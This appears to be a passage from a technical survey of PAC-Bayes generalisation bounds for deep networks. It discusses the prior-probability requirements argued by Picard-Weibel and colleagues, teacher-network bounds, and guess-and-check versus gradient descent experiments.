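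The same is true of any bound that depends on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and a divergence such as KL. Most PAC-Bayes bounds are of this kind, including the binary KL bound. Given any posterior, we can group the predictors by their empirical risk and spread the posterior's probability within each group in proportion to the prior. The average empirical risk stays the same, and the divergence can't increase, because this averages the density ratio $q/p$ within each group. The best posterior therefore needs to distinguish predictors only by their empirical risk. Bounds that also use the variance of the loss are an exception. In practice researchers restrict the posterior to Gaussians, which makes flatness matter, but this restriction can't make the best bound tighter.

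Picard-Weibel and colleagues then calculate how much probability a prior must give to good predictors. To get a guarantee of $G$ from Catoni's bound, we need

$$\mathbb{E}_Pe^{-\lambda\hat R}\ \ge\ \frac1\delta\,e^{-\lambda G+\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=4nG$, where it equals $e^{-2nG^2}/\delta$. For a guarantee of 1.5% with 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.035$, this is $e^{-27}/0.035\approx5.4\times10^{-11}$. Here $\lambda=3{,}600$, so a predictor with a training error of 1.67% contributes only $e^{-60}$, and almost the whole amount must come from predictors with lower errors. After allowing for every other choice of $\lambda$, their theorem requires a prior probability of at least $5.3\times10^{-12}$ on predictors with a training error of at most 1.67% (the paper's text gives 1.65%).

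Five in a trillion sounds like a small demand, but it is about the chance of 37 heads in a row. A prior that meets it can therefore identify a suitable set of MNIST classifiers in about 37 bits, whereas the best compressed MNIST network of Lotfi and colleagues took about 3,000 bits to describe. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare it with priors that know nothing about the labels:

- If a classifier guesses each of the 60,000 labels independently, the chance of so few errors is below $10^{-50{,}000}$.
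- If the prior already sorts the images perfectly into ten groups and only matches groups to digits at random, the chance is $1/10!$, or about $2.8\times10^{-7}$, which is enough.
- If it sorts them perfectly into 20 equal groups and labels each at random, the chance of getting them all right is $10^{-20}$, hundreds of millions of times too small.

The prior must therefore contain a great deal of knowledge about images before it sees any of them.

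However, the number depends heavily on the choice of bound. Catoni's linear bound is loose when errors are rare. With the binary KL bound and no training errors, a guarantee of 1.5% allows a divergence of up to 897 nats, so it would be enough for the prior to give perfect predictors a probability of about $10^{-390}$. In the comparison with groups, a prior that labels its groups at random would suffice with 389 perfect groups instead of ten. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds have weaker requirements, but reply that these bounds still depend only on the risks of predictors drawn from the prior.

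They also doubt that random weights provide a suitable prior for deep networks. The outputs of an infinitely wide, fully connected network with random weights form a Gaussian process. As the network becomes deeper, these outputs lose all sensitivity to the input, so they no longer differ from one image to another.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight" when the prior comes from part of the data. They view the compression priors of Lotfi and colleagues more favourably, since those bounds show that a preference for compressible networks puts enough probability on good ones. But Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit this success to the idea of compression, not to the PAC-Bayes theorem that turns it into a guarantee.

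This disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Wilson also attributes generalisation to a preference for simple solutions and uses the theorem to show that this preference is enough. Neither position explains why networks that perform well on natural data should have a non-negligible probability under a prior chosen without using those data.

### A small network inside a large one

This probability may come from the redundancy of large networks. *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2025) builds on a 2024 result by Buzaglo and colleagues about a learner that draws weights at random until the network fits all its training data. Suppose a small network, the teacher, labels every input correctly. A large network can reproduce the teacher in many ways, because most of its weights can take any value once a few others switch off the unneeded units.

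The disintegrated bound for a single draw shows why this helps. Let each weight take one of $k$ values, and suppose the large network computes the teacher's function whenever $r$ particular weights have the right values. A random network then fits the training data with probability at least $k^{-r}$. The posterior is the prior restricted to networks that fit, so its density is at most $k^r$ times the prior's. With no training errors, the bound becomes

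$$R(w)\le\frac{r\ln k+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

The number of free weights doesn't appear. With random labels no small teacher exists, so $r$ must be large and the bound is uninformative.

This gives a reason, based on both the architecture and the data, for the prior to favour good networks. It is the right kind of answer to the objection of Picard-Weibel and colleagues, but the number of prescribed weights matters too. With 256 possible values per weight, 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.035$, a guarantee of at most 20% error allows about 2,160 prescribed weights. A guarantee of 1.5% allows only 160, while a single hidden unit connected to every pixel of an MNIST image has 784. This counts only copies of one teacher, so the true probability of fitting the data may be much higher.

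Dziugaite and Roy also prove a version for Gibbs posteriors in which the teacher may make errors, and their slides on the paper mention nonvacuous bounds for MNIST. They then use the theorem in reverse, to learn about the data. Let $C(\varepsilon)$ be the size of the smallest network with a risk of at most $\varepsilon$. Up to constants, their bound on the risk is the smallest value of

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\,C(\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

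over all $\varepsilon$. If $C(\varepsilon)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-p}$, the two terms balance at $\varepsilon=n^{-1/(p+1)}$, so the risk falls as a power of $n$, as it does in practice. If the measured error falls more slowly than this, the data must be more complex than assumed. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiment, for example, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. If the theorem covered those networks, which SGD trained, $C(\varepsilon)$ would have to grow at least about as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1.3}$, and halving the error would take a teacher about 2.5 times as large.

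The simple argument requires weights rounded to $k$ values, because with continuous weights an exact copy of the teacher has probability zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removes this restriction for ReLU networks of any depth. It lets the teacher's weights vary within narrow intervals, keeps the weights from the teacher's units to all other units small, and gives these other units strongly negative biases so that their output is always zero. The weights leaving these other units can then take any permitted value. With a teacher 20 units wide inside a network 1,000 units wide, this frees 980,000 of the million weights between two layers.

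For a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$ and a teacher network of width $w$, their bound on the error of a random network that fits the data is of order $wWD/n$, times a logarithmic factor that can grow with the teacher's depth. A parameter-counting bound would have $W^2D$ in place of $wWD$. Their bound holds for the smallest teacher that exists, and its size does not have to be known in advance.

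The improvement is large, but the bound is still too loose to be useful for ordinary networks. With $W=1{,}000$, $D=5$ and $w=20$, the product $wWD$ is 100,000 instead of 5 million. For MNIST-sized inputs and a teacher of depth 2, the logarithmic factor can be about 65 at a precision of 0.1. With 60,000 examples, the bound is then over 100 times the largest possible error rate, even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1.

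Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change $m$ of the training labels. The random network must fit the wrong labels too, yet its error on new data is at most of order $W(wD+m)/n$, again up to logarithmic factors. This proves that a network can memorise some wrong labels and still have low error on new data. At a width of 1,000, however, changing one label in a thousand is enough to make the bound vacuous.

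### Networks found without gradient descent

According to the volume hypothesis, among weight vectors with a low training loss, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't. Guess and check tests this directly by drawing random weights until a network fits the data. If networks found this way generalise well, the explanation for generalisation can't depend on SGD.

Wilson cites two studies in support. Geiping and colleagues (2021) trained large residual networks with gradient descent on the full dataset and nearly matched SGD's accuracy, so minibatch noise was not essential. Chiang and colleagues (2022) found that guess and check could also give competitive results. Guess-and-check experiments have to be small, because the expected number of draws is one divided by the prior probability of fitting the data. At a probability of $5.4\times10^{-11}$, each success takes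 about 19 billion draws on average.

Wilson argues from this evidence that an optimiser would have to be "actively adversarial" to find bad solutions. That conclusion is too strong if it rests on volume alone. Suppose bad solutions take up a millionth of the low-loss region. An optimiser would still reach them half the time if it favoured them by a factor of a million, which is only about 14 nats. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, small shifts in every weight can change probability densities by thousands of nats. Gradient descent could therefore favour good or bad solutions far more than random sampling would, without being designed to.

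Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network that multiplies several weight matrices together. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and does worse than gradient descent in this case. With greater depth, guess and check generalises better. Madhow and Wang's upper limit on the error also becomes weaker with width, but this doesn't show that the actual error rises.

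The experiments conflict as well. In some, networks found by sampling at random until the training error reached zero generalised poorly, while estimates of volume based on molecular dynamics, a simulation method from physics, supported the volume hypothesis. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) points out that these experiments used training sets of very different sizes. It studies sizes in between, using an algorithm that estimates how much of weight space has each combination of training and test accuracy. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. The networks were binary, which makes their weight space easier to sample than an ordinary network's.
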